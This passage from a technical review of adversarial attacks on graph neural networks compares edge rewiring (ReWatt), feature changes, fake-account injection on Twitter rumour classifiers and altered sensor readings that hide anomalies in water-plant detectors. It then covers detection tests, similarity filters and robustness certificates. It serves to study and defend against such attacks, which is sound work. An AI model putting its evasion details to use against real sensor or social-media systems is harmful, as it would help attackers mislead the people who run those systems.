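| Move Eli's reply from Dev to Ana | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Raise Eli's feature to 2 | 1.82 | 5.25 |
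| Raise Eli's feature to 3 | 2.53 | 5.95 |
| Add Fay with feature 1 | 1.39 | 5.62 |
| Add Fay with feature 0 | 1.39 | 4.91 |

Eli's feature reaches only Dev in one layer, while the rewiring changes every weight in the thread. Fay's reply raises Ben's degree from 1 to 2, which reduces the weight of Ben's contribution to Ana even if Fay's feature is zero. With max pooling, the rewiring has a larger effect than doubling Eli's feature but a smaller one than tripling it, so which attack looks stronger depends on how large a feature change the rules allow.

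Ma and colleagues use the eigenvalues of the Laplacian to argue that rewiring is hard to notice, but by that measure feature attacks are even harder to notice. The Laplacian depends only on the edges, so a feature attack leaves every eigenvalue unchanged. An injection adds one eigenvalue per new node and raises the sum of the eigenvalues by 2 for every new edge. A monitor that checked only the Laplacian could therefore detect every injection but would miss all feature attacks. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) similarly objects to degree-based tests because shuffling the features among the nodes leaves all degrees unchanged but can completely change the graph's meaning.

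### Does a rewiring change features too?

Ma and colleagues do not say in their preprint which features ReWatt's classifier used, and the Reddit and IMDB collections usually come without any. If the classifier used node degrees instead, as is common, every rewiring should also change the features of s and t.

The effect of rewiring then also depends on whether the features are updated before the classifier runs on the altered graph. For example, an attacker could move Eli's reply from Dev to Ana in a version of Ana's thread where each person's feature is their degree. The largest value after one layer rises from 1.97 to 2.50 if X keeps the old degrees, but only to 2.00 if the degrees are recomputed. The sum of the values falls from 8.78 to 8.50 with the old degrees and rises to 10.00 with the new ones.

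An attack that worked with stale features might therefore fail on a system that recomputes them, or the reverse. This would not be a problem if the classifier used the same constant feature for every node.

### Who can make these changes?

Wan and colleagues consider it impractical to modify existing accounts and tweets when attacking social networks, so they allow attackers only to add new accounts. *PEANUT* also argues for injection because changing existing users, items or relationships is generally infeasible in social networks, citation graphs and recommendation systems.

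The objection is convincing for other people's links, but participants can often change their own, as Eli can. Injection can also make later rewiring possible, because an attacker who has opened 20 accounts controls everything those accounts post and can move their replies.

In other systems, existing records are easier to change than the graph. In a water treatment plant, for example, an intruder who takes over a few sensors can falsify their readings but cannot easily alter the connections between sensors, which reflect pipes and physical processes. The most realistic attack therefore depends on who controls the nodes, their records and their links.

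### Fake accounts in Twitter rumours

Wan and colleagues also tested GRABNEL as an injection attack on a GCN that labels rumours on Twitter as true, false or mixed. Each graph is a cascade, meaning a tweet and the retweets and replies that follow it. A node represents a tweet and the account that posted it, and an edge represents a retweet or reply. After removing cascades with fewer than five nodes and balancing the three labels, they had 4,746 graphs.

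The attacker could add at most 5% as many nodes as the cascade already had. Each new node could have at most as many edges as an average existing node, to limit suspicious activity. Every node also needs features, and Wan and colleagues set these to resemble a new bot account trying to blend in:

- The rumour's topic is the same as for the rest of the cascade.
- The date of the tweet is the latest in the cascade.
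- The account's age, number of followers and number of accounts followed are the lowest in the cascade, and the same rule sets whether Twitter has verified the account and whether anyone has retweeted the tweet.
- The account's level of activity is the cascade's median.

GRABNEL reduced the classifier's effectiveness by about a third. Random search also did reasonably well, because most cascades are small enough for it to try nearly every option. The result shows that the classifier is vulnerable to a few new accounts, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker needs a sophisticated search to exploit this.

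The attack leaves the correct label unchanged, since a rumour's truth does not depend on who retweets it. Any wrong label counts as a success, including a change from "true" to "mixed". The reported figure therefore does not show how often an attacker could make a false rumour pass as true, which is probably what someone spreading one would want.

The limits are also hard to apply to small cascades. Five per cent of a cascade with fewer than 20 nodes is less than one account, so the attacker must round up to add any. If each retweet or reply has exactly one parent, a cascade of N nodes has N − 1 edges, and the average node has slightly fewer than two edges. A new account with one edge fits this pattern. Rounding the edge limit up to two would let the account connect to two existing nodes and create a loop, which no genuine cascade of this kind contains.

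### Altered readings in sensor networks

Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, study an attacker who can change features but not edges. The GNN under attack predicts each sensor's next reading from recent readings across the network, and raises an alarm if the actual reading is far from the prediction. The attacker wants to hide a real anomaly at one sensor or cause a false alarm there, but cannot change that sensor's readings, so the attack, called BETA, changes the readings of up to five other sensors.

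BETA works in four steps:

1. The attacker queries the detector and trains a substitute model on its answers for the target sensor.
2. An explanation method finds the part of the graph that most influences the substitute's answer.
3. If that part contains more than five other sensors, the attacker keeps the five with the highest eigenvector centrality, a measure that favours nodes connected to other central nodes.
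4. The attacker follows the substitute's gradients to change those sensors' readings, by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Xaviar and Ardakanian tested two detectors, GDN and TopoGDN, on data from a water treatment plant (SWaT), a water distribution network (WADI) and air quality sensors in Fresno (SJVAir). The table gives F1 scores, which are high only when the detector catches most anomalies and raises few false alarms.

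| Detector and network | No attack | Random readings at five sensors | BETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN, SJVAir | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| GDN, SWaT | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| GDN, WADI | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| TopoGDN, SJVAir | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| TopoGDN, SWaT | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| TopoGDN, WADI | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

On average, BETA lowered the F1 score by 50 percentage points for GDN and 36 for TopoGDN. BETA did more damage than the random baseline with much smaller changes, since the baseline could replace readings with any value in a sensor's normal range. Still, random readings were enough to ruin GDN's performance on the air quality data, which suggests that this detector was fragile.

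Altering one sensor was sometimes enough to cause many wrong decisions about the target. Against GDN on the air quality data, it cut the share of correct decisions from 86% to 50%. Altering six sensors cut the share to 25%, and altering every sensor except the target cut it to 23%. On WADI, the largest network, the share fell only from 90% to 88% with one altered sensor and to 62% with six.

The choice of sensors mattered more than the method for altering their readings. Xaviar and Ardakanian found that choosing sensors with BETA and altering their readings with Nettack made a stronger attack than choosing sensors with Nettack and altering their readings with BETA. An attacker who rewires edges faces a similar problem, since each change is simple but finding the right place to make it is hard.

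Besides five compromised sensors, BETA requires the attacker to know the detector's graph, be able to query the detector and know whether the target's reading is truly anomalous. The attacker must also see every other sensor's current readings. The threat model allows this by having the compromised sensors delay their own data while the attacker intercepts the rest.

Xaviar and Ardakanian call changes below 0.1 imperceptible, but they chose this threshold rather than deriving it from a test with operators or monitoring software. A change of 0.1 is a tenth of a sensor's recorded range. If the sensor measures the level of a water tank, a second gauge might reveal a change of that size.

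BETA leaves the edges in place but can change their weights. Both detectors use attention, which calculates each neighbour's weight partly from that neighbour's readings. In a GCN, the weights depend only on node degrees, so a feature attack does not change them.

### Feature attacks that change every node

An attacker with access to all records can spread the change across the whole graph. The result that the worst feature change is larger at hubs comes from a formula in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* for a GCN without ReLU:

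ΔX = √γ · v · wᵀ

where γ limits the sum of the squared changes. The vector v has length 1 and one entry per node, proportional to √(d + 1) for a node of degree d. The vector w also has length 1 and gives the combination of features to which the model's weights are most sensitive. The graph alone determines how much to change each node, and the model alone determines in which direction.

The largest squared change a feature attack can cause in the output is λγ, where λ depends only on the model's weights. The shape of the graph does not affect this limit. In Kenlay and colleagues' bound for double edge swaps, by contrast, the possible effect shrinks as the degrees of the affected nodes grow. A well-connected graph may therefore be fairly safe from a single edge swap without being any safer from the worst feature attack.

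To use the formula, the attacker needs the model's weights or a good approximation of them. On graphs with continuous features, attacks built for a GCN kept 97–104% of their effectiveness against four other kinds of GNN. The formula also produces small changes at every node, which is impossible when each feature is either 0 or 1. For such data, the attacker has to choose a limited number of entries to flip, which only approximates the ideal change.

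### Can new nodes do more harm than new edges?

Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, injection can do at least as much harm to a node classifier as editing edges or features with the same budget. They prove this by replacing each edit with a new node that has the same effect.

Suppose an edge attack adds an edge between the target u and some node v from another class. The injection attacker instead adds a node w and connects it to both. For a one-layer GCN without ReLU, w affects u exactly as v would have if its features are

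X_w = √(3 / (d_v + 1)) · X_v

where d_v is v's degree before the attack, including its self-loop. The 3 is the degree of w, which has edges to u and v as well as its own self-loop. If v has one neighbour, then d_v is 2 and w is an exact copy of v. If v has more neighbours, w is a weaker copy. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to more layers.

The attacker has now matched the edge attack and can still adjust the features of w, because the attacker created w. The features of v were fixed because v already existed. If any adjustment to the features of w increases the damage, injection does more damage than the edge attack.

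The proof assumes that the model is linear, that no node in the original graph is isolated, that both attackers find their best attack and that the budgets are small compared with the graph. It also lets injected features take any value between the lowest and highest in the data. This is generous to the attacker, who cannot, for example, choose the age of a new Twitter account or give it a million followers.

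The comparison also depends on how the budget counts changes. Chen and colleagues count one injected node as one edited edge, although the new node brings two edges and a full set of features. If the budget counted edges, the attacker could inject only half as many nodes to replace added edges, and the proof would no longer guarantee the result.

The argument is also less precise for deletions than for additions, which matters for a comparison with ReWatt because a rewiring includes a deletion. To cancel v's influence on u exactly, the new node would typically need features that point roughly away from v's. Such features may not exist, because values such as account age or word counts cannot be negative.

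The match holds at the target u but generally not at v, because an added edge brings u's features to v, while the injected node brings its own. The difference at v does not matter when the attacker only wants to change the label of u, but it can affect a graph classifier, which pools the vectors of all the nodes. The proof therefore does not show that an injection can always match a rewiring against graph classifiers, which ReWatt attacks.

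### Why the extra damage leaves a trace

The freedom that makes injection powerful can also make it easy to detect. To push u towards a wrong label, the attacker gives w features that differ more and more from those typical of u's class. Chen and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the similarity between u and w never rises as the attacker optimises w. They also find that, on real graphs, injection disturbs the similarity between each node and its neighbours' combined features much more than edge changes do.

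In Chen and colleagues' experiments, injection did more damage than edge changes against undefended models. Against models with a defence that removes edges between dissimilar nodes, injection did little or no damage, while edge changes still altered some predictions.

They also offer a proof that the defence makes injection no more harmful than adding edges, but the proof assumes that a node's class completely determines its features. With three classes, two nodes then have a similarity of 1 if they share a class and −0.5 if they do not. The defence removes every edge whose similarity is no higher than the lowest in the original graph. If the original graph has even one edge between classes, the defence removes all edges between classes, including those that an ordinary edge attack adds. Both attacks then fail at the target, so the evidence that injection does worse comes from the experiments.

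Chen and colleagues responded with HAO, a method that rewards the attacker for keeping each injected node similar to its neighbours. The table shows its effect on one injection attack, ATDGIA, on the citation graph Cora.

| | Best defence based on similarity | Average over all models tested |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.7% | 84.7% |
| ATDGIA | 83.1% | 61.1% |
| ATDGIA with HAO | 42.2% | 58.1% |

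HAO cuts the accuracy of the best similarity-based defence to 42.2%, well below the 61.8% of a simple model that ignores edges. Its effect on the overall average is much smaller, because resembling the neighbours makes the attack somewhat weaker against undefended models. A rewiring attacker has less room for this disguise, since t's features already exist and the attacker can only choose which t to use.

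### Recent injection attacks

*PEANUT* presents PEA, an injection attack that uses the vectors the victim model computes for the nodes. The attacker needs to obtain these vectors only once, and does not have to train a substitute model or search through many queries. In a simplified GNN with two layers and no ReLU, new nodes whose features are all zero can still change the output because they create new paths between existing nodes. Information travels from one existing node to a new node in the first layer, and then to another existing node in the second.

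If B holds the weights of the edges between existing and new nodes, PEA looks for the B that makes BBᵀZ as large as possible. The solution is

B = Δ · u₁ · vᵀ

where Δ limits the overall size of B, u₁ is the main eigenvector of ZZᵀ and v is any vector of length 1. The entry of u₁ for each existing node determines how strongly the new nodes connect to it. The size of BBᵀZ is then Δ² times the largest singular value of Z. If all new edges had weight 1, Δ² would be the maximum number of new edges.

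In this basic form, PEA is less realistic than its use of new nodes suggests. The eigenvector generally assigns different fractional weights to many nodes, but a reply on Reddit is either present or absent, so the attacker would need to write edge weights directly into the model's input. For whole-graph tasks, the attacker must also see the node vectors before pooling, which an ordinary user of a classifier would not receive, while ReWatt needs only the final label.

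PEA applies to a wider range of tasks than most injection attacks, including graph regression, where a model predicts a number such as a property of a molecule. *PEANUT* notes that most earlier injection work focused on node classification and often relied on reinforcement learning or a new search for each graph. One exception it reviews is an attack that injects nodes to change the labels of whole graphs, where the attacker sees only the predicted label. Because that attack has the same goal and access as ReWatt, it would be a good one to compare with ReWatt directly.

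### Budgets without a common unit

In a Twitter cascade with 100 nodes and 99 edges, ReWatt's highest ratio, 3%, allows 2.97 rewirings, or about six edge flips. Wan and colleagues' injection rule allows five new accounts. If each may have two edges, the attacker can add ten edges and must also supply 40 feature values, eight for each account. Neither limit determines how much an attacker should be allowed to change the features of existing accounts.

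BETA's limit is hard to translate into either of these. BETA lets the attacker alter five sensors, which make up 12% of the air quality network but only 4% of WADI. The detector reads 100 measurements per sensor at a time, so the attacker can alter 500 numbers, each by at most 0.1.

Some papers add different kinds of changes together. In the budget formula that Ngo and colleagues use, changing a feature by 1 uses as much of the budget as adding or deleting an edge. This is at least easy to interpret when every feature is 0 or 1, such as whether a paper contains a certain word. With raw follower counts, though, one extra follower would use as much of the budget as a new edge. Rescaling the counts would change how much of the budget each extra follower uses, without making the attack any easier or harder to carry out.

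The money and effort an attack requires might be a better common measure. Xaviar and Ardakanian point out that some sensors are harder to compromise than others and suggest weighing that difficulty against each sensor's influence. The same approach could compare the price of a new account with the difficulty of getting someone else's reply removed. Both would vary between platforms and over time, so a result for one site might not apply to another.

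### Tests on the same model and data

Chen and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison because they test edge changes and injections against the same node classifiers. Their edge attack can add or delete edges outside the training graph and has no two-hop rule. They leave out feature changes, citing earlier evidence that edge changes do more harm.

Other comparisons cover only one kind of attack. Wan and colleagues compare free edge flips, short edge flips and two-hop rewirings on proteins, but test injection on a different dataset, Twitter cascades. Xaviar and Ardakanian use only the part of Nettack that changes features. Ma and colleagues compare ReWatt with other edge attacks. Ngo and colleagues' benchmark includes neither injection nor two-hop rewiring.

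None of these studies compares two-hop rewiring with a feature attack or an injection attack on the same model and data. At its largest budget, ReWatt changed the labels of more than a third of the REDDIT-MULTI-12K test threads. This figure is not directly comparable with GRABNEL's reduction of about a third on Twitter, because the two results involve different classifiers, kinds of access and definitions of success.

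Ngo and colleagues show that such comparisons can mislead even among edge attacks. In many papers, researchers choose few target nodes with high degree, which are usually harder to attack, so the attacks look stronger. They also often test a new attack under better conditions than its rivals. Comparing different kinds of attack is harder still, because researchers must also decide how many new accounts or changed records should count as one rewiring.

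## Can a defender detect rewired edges or guarantee a prediction against them?

A defender who kept a copy of the original thread can find every rewiring by comparing the two edge lists. Detection is hard only for someone who has just the altered thread, or the altered thread and a few summary statistics of the original. Researchers who call an attack unnoticeable often mean that it passes a statistical test on such summaries. For ReWatt, Ma and colleagues relied on component counts and eigenvalues instead of these tests.

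### Tests on degrees

The likelihood-ratio test fits a statistical model, typically a power law, to the degrees in the original graph, then flags the altered graph if its degrees are too improbable under that model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no model. For every number k, it compares the share of nodes with at most k neighbours before and after the attack, and flags the graph if the largest difference exceeds a threshold. Researchers also apply it to clustering coefficients (how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other) and to each node's similarity to its neighbours.

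A rewiring changes only the degrees of s and t, so in a graph of n nodes it shifts the share at any k by at most 1/n, and M rewirings shift it by at most M/n. At the usual 5% significance level, the threshold is about 1.92/√n, which is 0.085 for the average REDDIT-MULTI-5K thread of 509 users. The 17 rewirings that ReWatt may make there at p = 3% can shift the share by at most 0.033, so the test cannot flag the attack, whichever edges the attacker picks. Reaching the threshold would take at least 44 rewirings.

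Rewirings also change a power-law fit less than additions do, because the fit depends on the sum of the logarithms of the degrees. Moving an edge from one node with 50 neighbours to another with 50 changes this sum by 0.0004, while adding an edge between them changes it by 0.04. The difference is proportionally smaller for nodes with few neighbours. If each node has two, the changes are 0.29 and 0.81.

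### Attackers can pass the tests on purpose

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined the likelihood-ratio test on degrees and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on degrees, clustering coefficients and similarity to neighbours. In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, they argue that tests like these assume a naive defender.

They began with PGD, a gradient-based attack, on the citation graph Cora, and let it add between 4% and 20% of the original number of edges. To simulate an attacker who knows the test, they generated four times as many candidate edges and repeatedly picked the one that kept the test's score lowest. This cut the scores by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four tests. The attack's effect on accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, and it increased for two of the tests.

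The tests also miss small attacks. When Jo and colleagues added the edges one at a time, the scores stayed near zero until the new edges reached 5% to 12% of the original edge count, and no test showed a significant difference below 10%. ReWatt adds edges equal to at most 3% of the original count and deletes the same number. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that an attack is hard to notice.

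### A learned score for every edge

Jo and colleagues propose a learned measure, HideNSeek. Its main part is an edge scorer called LEO, which estimates how likely each edge is to belong to the original graph. LEO combines three sources of information:

- A GNN computes node vectors from the graph as it stands, and a small layer scores each pair of vectors.
- A second GNN does the same on a new graph that LEO infers, in case attack edges have distorted the given one.
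- A similarity measure, such as the cosine similarity of the two nodes' features, scores the pair directly.

For each pair of nodes, LEO also learns how much weight to give each of the three scores. It trains on the altered graph without labels for the false edges, so it treats the existing edges as genuine and an equal number of randomly chosen missing edges as false. Because the attacker added some of the existing edges, LEO drops the lowest-scoring edges from its genuine examples as training proceeds.

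HideNSeek summarizes the edge scores as an AUROC, the probability that a random original edge scores higher than a random attack edge. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUROC compares rankings, it can be high even when there are only a few attack edges among thousands of genuine ones. Computing it requires the original graph, so HideNSeek is a measure for researchers, and a defender without that graph could use only LEO's scores.

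The tests covered five attacks on six graphs used for node classification, with changes equal to 10% of the edges. LEO separated attack edges from original ones better than all eleven competing methods in 23 of 28 cases. The table gives AUROC values for DICE, the attack closest to rewiring, which deletes edges within a class and adds the same number between classes.

| Graph | LEO | Cosine similarity of features | Model using only degrees |
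|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.899 | 0.809 | 0.663 |
| Citeseer | 0.942 | 0.896 | 0.622 |
| LastFMAsia | 0.941 | 0.842 | 0.811 |
| Chameleon | 0.960 | 0.562 | 0.844 |
| Squirrel | 0.938 | 0.480 | 0.886 |

These values are high, but a detector that achieves them would still raise many false alarms. On Cora, an AUROC of 0.899 means that, on average, about 530 of the 5,278 genuine edges look more suspicious than a given attack edge.

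### How would a two-hop rewiring score?

Jo and colleagues did not test two-hop rewiring. DICE keeps the number of edges constant, as ReWatt does, but its new edges can join distant nodes and need not share an endpoint with the deleted ones.

In a large sparse graph like Cora, two-hop rewirings would probably be harder for LEO to find. LEO learns to distinguish genuine edges from random pairs of unconnected nodes, most of which are far apart. Nodes two hops apart have overlapping neighborhoods and often similar features, so an edge between them looks more like a genuine one.

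The result could be the opposite in a thread where nearly everybody replies to one poster. Almost all missing edges there join two repliers, and so does a rewired edge, so the rewired edge looks exactly like LEO's examples of false edges. Unfortunately, a genuine reply from one replier to another also looks like those examples.

LEO would also need changes before it could work on ReWatt's collections. The average IMDB-MULTI graph has 66 edges and only 12 unconnected node pairs, too few to give each edge a matching false example. A defender would have to train one scorer on many graphs. These collections also usually have no node features, so the similarity score would contribute nothing.

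Each rewiring deletes one edge and adds another, but LEO is not designed to detect the deletion. HideNSeek counts only added edges as attack edges, and a deleted edge is one of very many pairs of nodes with no edge between them.

### Removing edges between dissimilar nodes

A defender can remove suspicious edges instead of raising an alarm. Jaccard filtering deletes an edge if its two nodes share few features, such as two papers with few words in common. GNNGuard compares the nodes' vectors inside the network and reduces the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes, sometimes to zero. LEO's scores can also be used to filter edges. When Jo and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring edges before training, a GNN already designed to resist attacks was up to 12.4% more accurate than with the next best filter.

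In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, GNNGuard was the best defence on three citation graphs, where linked papers usually share a subject. With one edge change per target, seven attacks succeeded on an average of 5.01% of targets under evasion and 5.92% under poisoning. On Cora, GNNGuard reduced Nettack's success rate under evasion to 6.8%, from 29.6% on an ordinary GCN.

Such filters fail when similarity barely distinguishes genuine edges from attack edges. In Chameleon and Squirrel, two graphs of linked Wikipedia pages, most links join pages of different classes. As the table of AUROC values shows, feature similarity detects attack edges in these graphs hardly better than guessing. In the benchmark, GNNGuard removed every edge of Chameleon. No attack then succeeded, because changed edges could no longer affect the model, but the model had also stopped using the graph. RUNG, another defence,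 did much better on Chameleon, cutting the success rate of the gradient-based attack FGA from 62.4% to 0.9% under evasion, though only from 66.4% to 16.4% under poisoning.

The filter works even worse on discussion threads without features. If everyone is given the same feature, all pairs are equally similar and the filter removes nothing. If the features are degrees coded as separate categories, a poster with 390 repliers looks completely unlike each of them, and the filter removes all the genuine replies.

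Even a perfect filter would undo only half of a rewiring, since it can remove the added edge f–t but cannot restore the deleted edge f–s. An attacker can also choose new neighbours that resemble the old ones, which is why a similarity filter barely weakened the Blackknife attack.

### What happens when the attacker knows the defence?

Ngo and colleagues tested this with PR-BCD, a gradient-based attack. The attacker computes gradients on a substitute GCN in the standard version and on the defended model itself in the adapted version. Ngo and colleagues compared the two versions against the defences ElasticGNN and RobustGCN, and describe the differences as marginal. With one change per target on Squirrel, adapting the attack raised its success rate under evasion from 12.1% to 12.9% against ElasticGNN and from 35.5% to 37.7% against RobustGCN.

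On Cora, the adapted attack did worse than the standard one, fooling RobustGCN on 49.3% of targets instead of 58.0% with two changes per target. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the standard attack's edges, so this result suggests a poor search and isn't evidence that knowing the defence is useless. Ngo and colleagues excluded attacks designed to defeat a defence's core mechanism, and they did not adapt any attack to GNNGuard. The 5% figure for GNNGuard therefore comes from attacks that were not tailored to it.

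They also found that a simple attack, which picks nodes by degree and features without using gradients or a substitute model, had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion tests against defended models. The more elaborate attacks may have lost their advantage because they were optimised against an undefended model.

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) notes that stronger, adapted attacks have broken earlier empirical defences. A defence's survival against every known attack is also little evidence that it will survive the next one, as the search-based attack EvA showed by outperforming earlier attacks.

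### Certificates from random noise

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a model's prediction for a given graph. K rewirings add at most K edges and delete at most K, so a certificate for any 2K edge additions or deletions also covers the rewirings.

The guarantee also applies when a thread may have been rewired before it reaches the classifier. Suppose it contains up to K rewirings, which take at most 2K flips to undo. If the defender can certify the received thread's label against 2K flips, the classifier must give the original thread the same label.

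Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain certificates. The defender makes many noisy copies of the graph, adding or removing the edge between each pair of nodes with a small probability. The classifier labels every copy, and the most frequent label becomes the prediction. *Certified Robustness of Graph Classification against Topology Attack with Randomized Smoothing* (Gao, Hu and Gong, 2020) applied this method to graph classifiers, and *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) developed a version for any GNN.

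Suppose the probability of a flip is 10% and one label wins 95% of the copies. If an attacker flips one pair in the original graph, no noisy copy becomes more than 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely as before. The other labels' share can therefore grow from 5% to at most 45%, so the prediction does not change. If the label had won only 94% of the copies, the other labels' share could reach 54% and the proof would fail. One rewiring flips two pairs, which raises the factor to 81, so the winning label needs more than 99.4% of the copies.

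The defender estimates these shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Wang and colleagues prove that no method using this kind of noise can certify more flips without assuming something about the classifier.

Certified accuracy is the share of test graphs that the model labels correctly and with a certificate for a given budget. For a GIN on the MUTAG molecules, it was 45% for 5 flips, 45% for 10 and 40% for 15. Fifteen flips are enough for seven rewirings, which would change about a third of the bonds in an average molecule. But about two thirds of the molecules in MUTAG belong to one class, so a program that always named this class would have a higher certified accuracy, around 66% for any budget.

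Applying equal noise to all node pairs works better for small molecules than for Reddit threads. In the average REDDIT-MULTI-5K thread, a flip probability of just 1% would add about 1,290 false edges to the 595 real ones. Sparsity-aware smoothing, a later variant, reduces this problem by using separate probabilities for adding and deleting edges.

### Certificates from voting

Li and Wang's AGNNCert gives guarantees that do not depend on sampling. It extends GNNCert, an earlier method for graph classification. The defender hashes the names of each edge's two nodes to assign the edge to one of several subgraphs. Each subgraph keeps all the nodes but only the edges assigned to it. The classifier labels each subgraph, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

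Adding or deleting an edge affects only one subgraph, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose a thread has 60 subgraphs, of which 41 vote for "worldnews" and 19 for "videos". Ten changed votes would leave "worldnews" ahead by 31 to 29, so the prediction is safe against any 10 edge additions or deletions. It is therefore safe against any five rewirings, since each one deletes an edge and adds another, which can change two votes.

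AGNNCert reached a certified accuracy of about 60% for 10 edge flips in graph classification. The table compares those 10 flips with the number ReWatt may use on an average graph. Fractions of a rewiring are rounded down for the Reddit threads and up for IMDB-MULTI.

| ReWatt's budget | Rewirings | Flips | Covered by a 10-flip certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-MULTI, p = 3% | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Any collection, K = 3 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
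| REDDIT-MULTI-12K, p = 1% | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K, p = 1% | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K, p = 2% | 11 | 22 | No |
| REDDIT-MULTI-12K, p = 3% | 13 | 26 | No |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K, p = 3% | 17 | 34 | No |

The certificate protects the voting classifier, not the single GCN that ReWatt attacked, so the 60% does not measure how many of Ma and colleagues' threads were safe. Larger budgets would also be harder to certify. To withstand 34 flips, the winning label needs a lead of more than 68 votes, which requires at least 69 subgraphs. Each would contain fewer than nine of the average thread's 595 edges, which may be too few for the classifier to recognise a topic.

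AGNNCert also covers altered features and injected nodes. For injected nodes, Li and Wang divide the graph a second way, keeping all of a node's outgoing edges in one subgraph. An injected node, such as a fake account, then affects a limited number of votes however many edges it has.

Most certificates count an addition and a deletion equally toward the budget. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends existing deterministic certificates for particular GNNs to unequal weights, which allows a somewhat closer fit to rewiring. If an addition counts as 2 and a deletion as 1, K rewirings use a budget of 3K, which permits at most 1.5K additions instead of the 2K permitted under equal weights. But it also permits up to 3K deletions, so it still covers many changes that no rewiring attacker could make.

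An attacker can try to reduce the number of predictions a defender can certify. Akhondzadeh and colleagues adapted EvA to choose edge flips that do this for node classifiers. The certificates that remain are still valid.

Some robustness proofs do not cover rewired edges. For graph classification, *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) defines robustness against changes in node features while the adjacency matrix stays fixed. Evasion certificates do not protect against an attacker who rewires the training data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) provides guarantees against that attack, but for node classification.

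### Exact verification

A prediction may be safe even when a certificate fails, because the proof may be too conservative. An exact verifier can determine whether it is safe. GNNev, from *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, expresses the permitted changes and the network's calculations as constraints and searches for a solution in which the network predicts a different label. It starts with the last layer alone. If this simplified problem has no solution, the prediction is safe and GNNev can leave out the earlier layers.

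The user specifies which edges may change and limits the number of changes across the whole graph and at each node. Per-node limits are little help against ReWatt, which can use its whole budget at one node, but they would suit a more restricted attacker, such as one who may move only one edge per node.

The table shows how many graphs GNNev could decide within 300 seconds each when the attacker may only delete edges, and how many of those it proved safe. The network here adds up the vectors of each node's neighbours.

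| Deletions allowed | MUTAG: decided, of 188 | MUTAG: safe | ENZYMES: decided, of 600 | ENZYMES: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 188 | 6 | 600 | 582 |
| 2 | 185 | 6 | 495 | 399 |
| 5 | 148 | 4 | 152 | 43 |
| 10 | 136 | 0 | 210 | 9 |

A single deletion could change the prediction for 182 of the 188 molecules. The ENZYMES figures are too favourable because this comparison checked the predicted class against only one of the other five.

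These graphs are small, averaging 18 nodes in MUTAG and 33 in ENZYMES, and the computation grows quickly with the number of edges that may change. For additions, the tests allowed only three randomly chosen missing edges per node, about a tenth of those in an average ENZYMES graph. GNNev also treats an undirected edge as two directed ones, so one rewiring, which deletes an edge and adds another, uses four units of its budget. Guaranteeing a prediction against ReWatt at p = 3% on an average REDDIT-MULTI-5K thread would require a budget of 68 and about 259,000 node pairs whose edges may change, far more than these experiments tested.

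Faster verifiers exist for node classification. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) presents RobLight, which decided all 2,708 Cora tasks with a budget of 10, in an average of 0.04 seconds each. In the same comparison, GNNev decided 1,656. However, a node's prediction depends only on its surroundings, while a graph classifier pools every node.

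### Guarding against rewirings alone

A certificate for free edge flips can understate robustness to rewiring, because it covers far more changes than a rewiring attacker can make. In the thread with one poster and 390 repliers, there are 151,710 possible first rewirings but about 2.9 billion ways to flip two pairs of nodes. If even one of those ways changes the label, the thread cannot be certified for two flips, even if no rewiring changes the label.

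For very small budgets, a defender can avoid this problem by trying every rewiring. An IMDB-MULTI graph with 13 actors and 66 edges allows at most 240 rewirings, so running the classifier on each result shows whether any single rewiring changes the label. Two rewirings in a row give fewer than 60,000 sequences, which is still manageable. ReWatt's success rate of 22.3% at K = 1 is only a lower limit on the share of vulnerable IMDB-MULTI graphs, and this check would give the exact share. The Reddit threads at p = 3% have far too many sequences to try.
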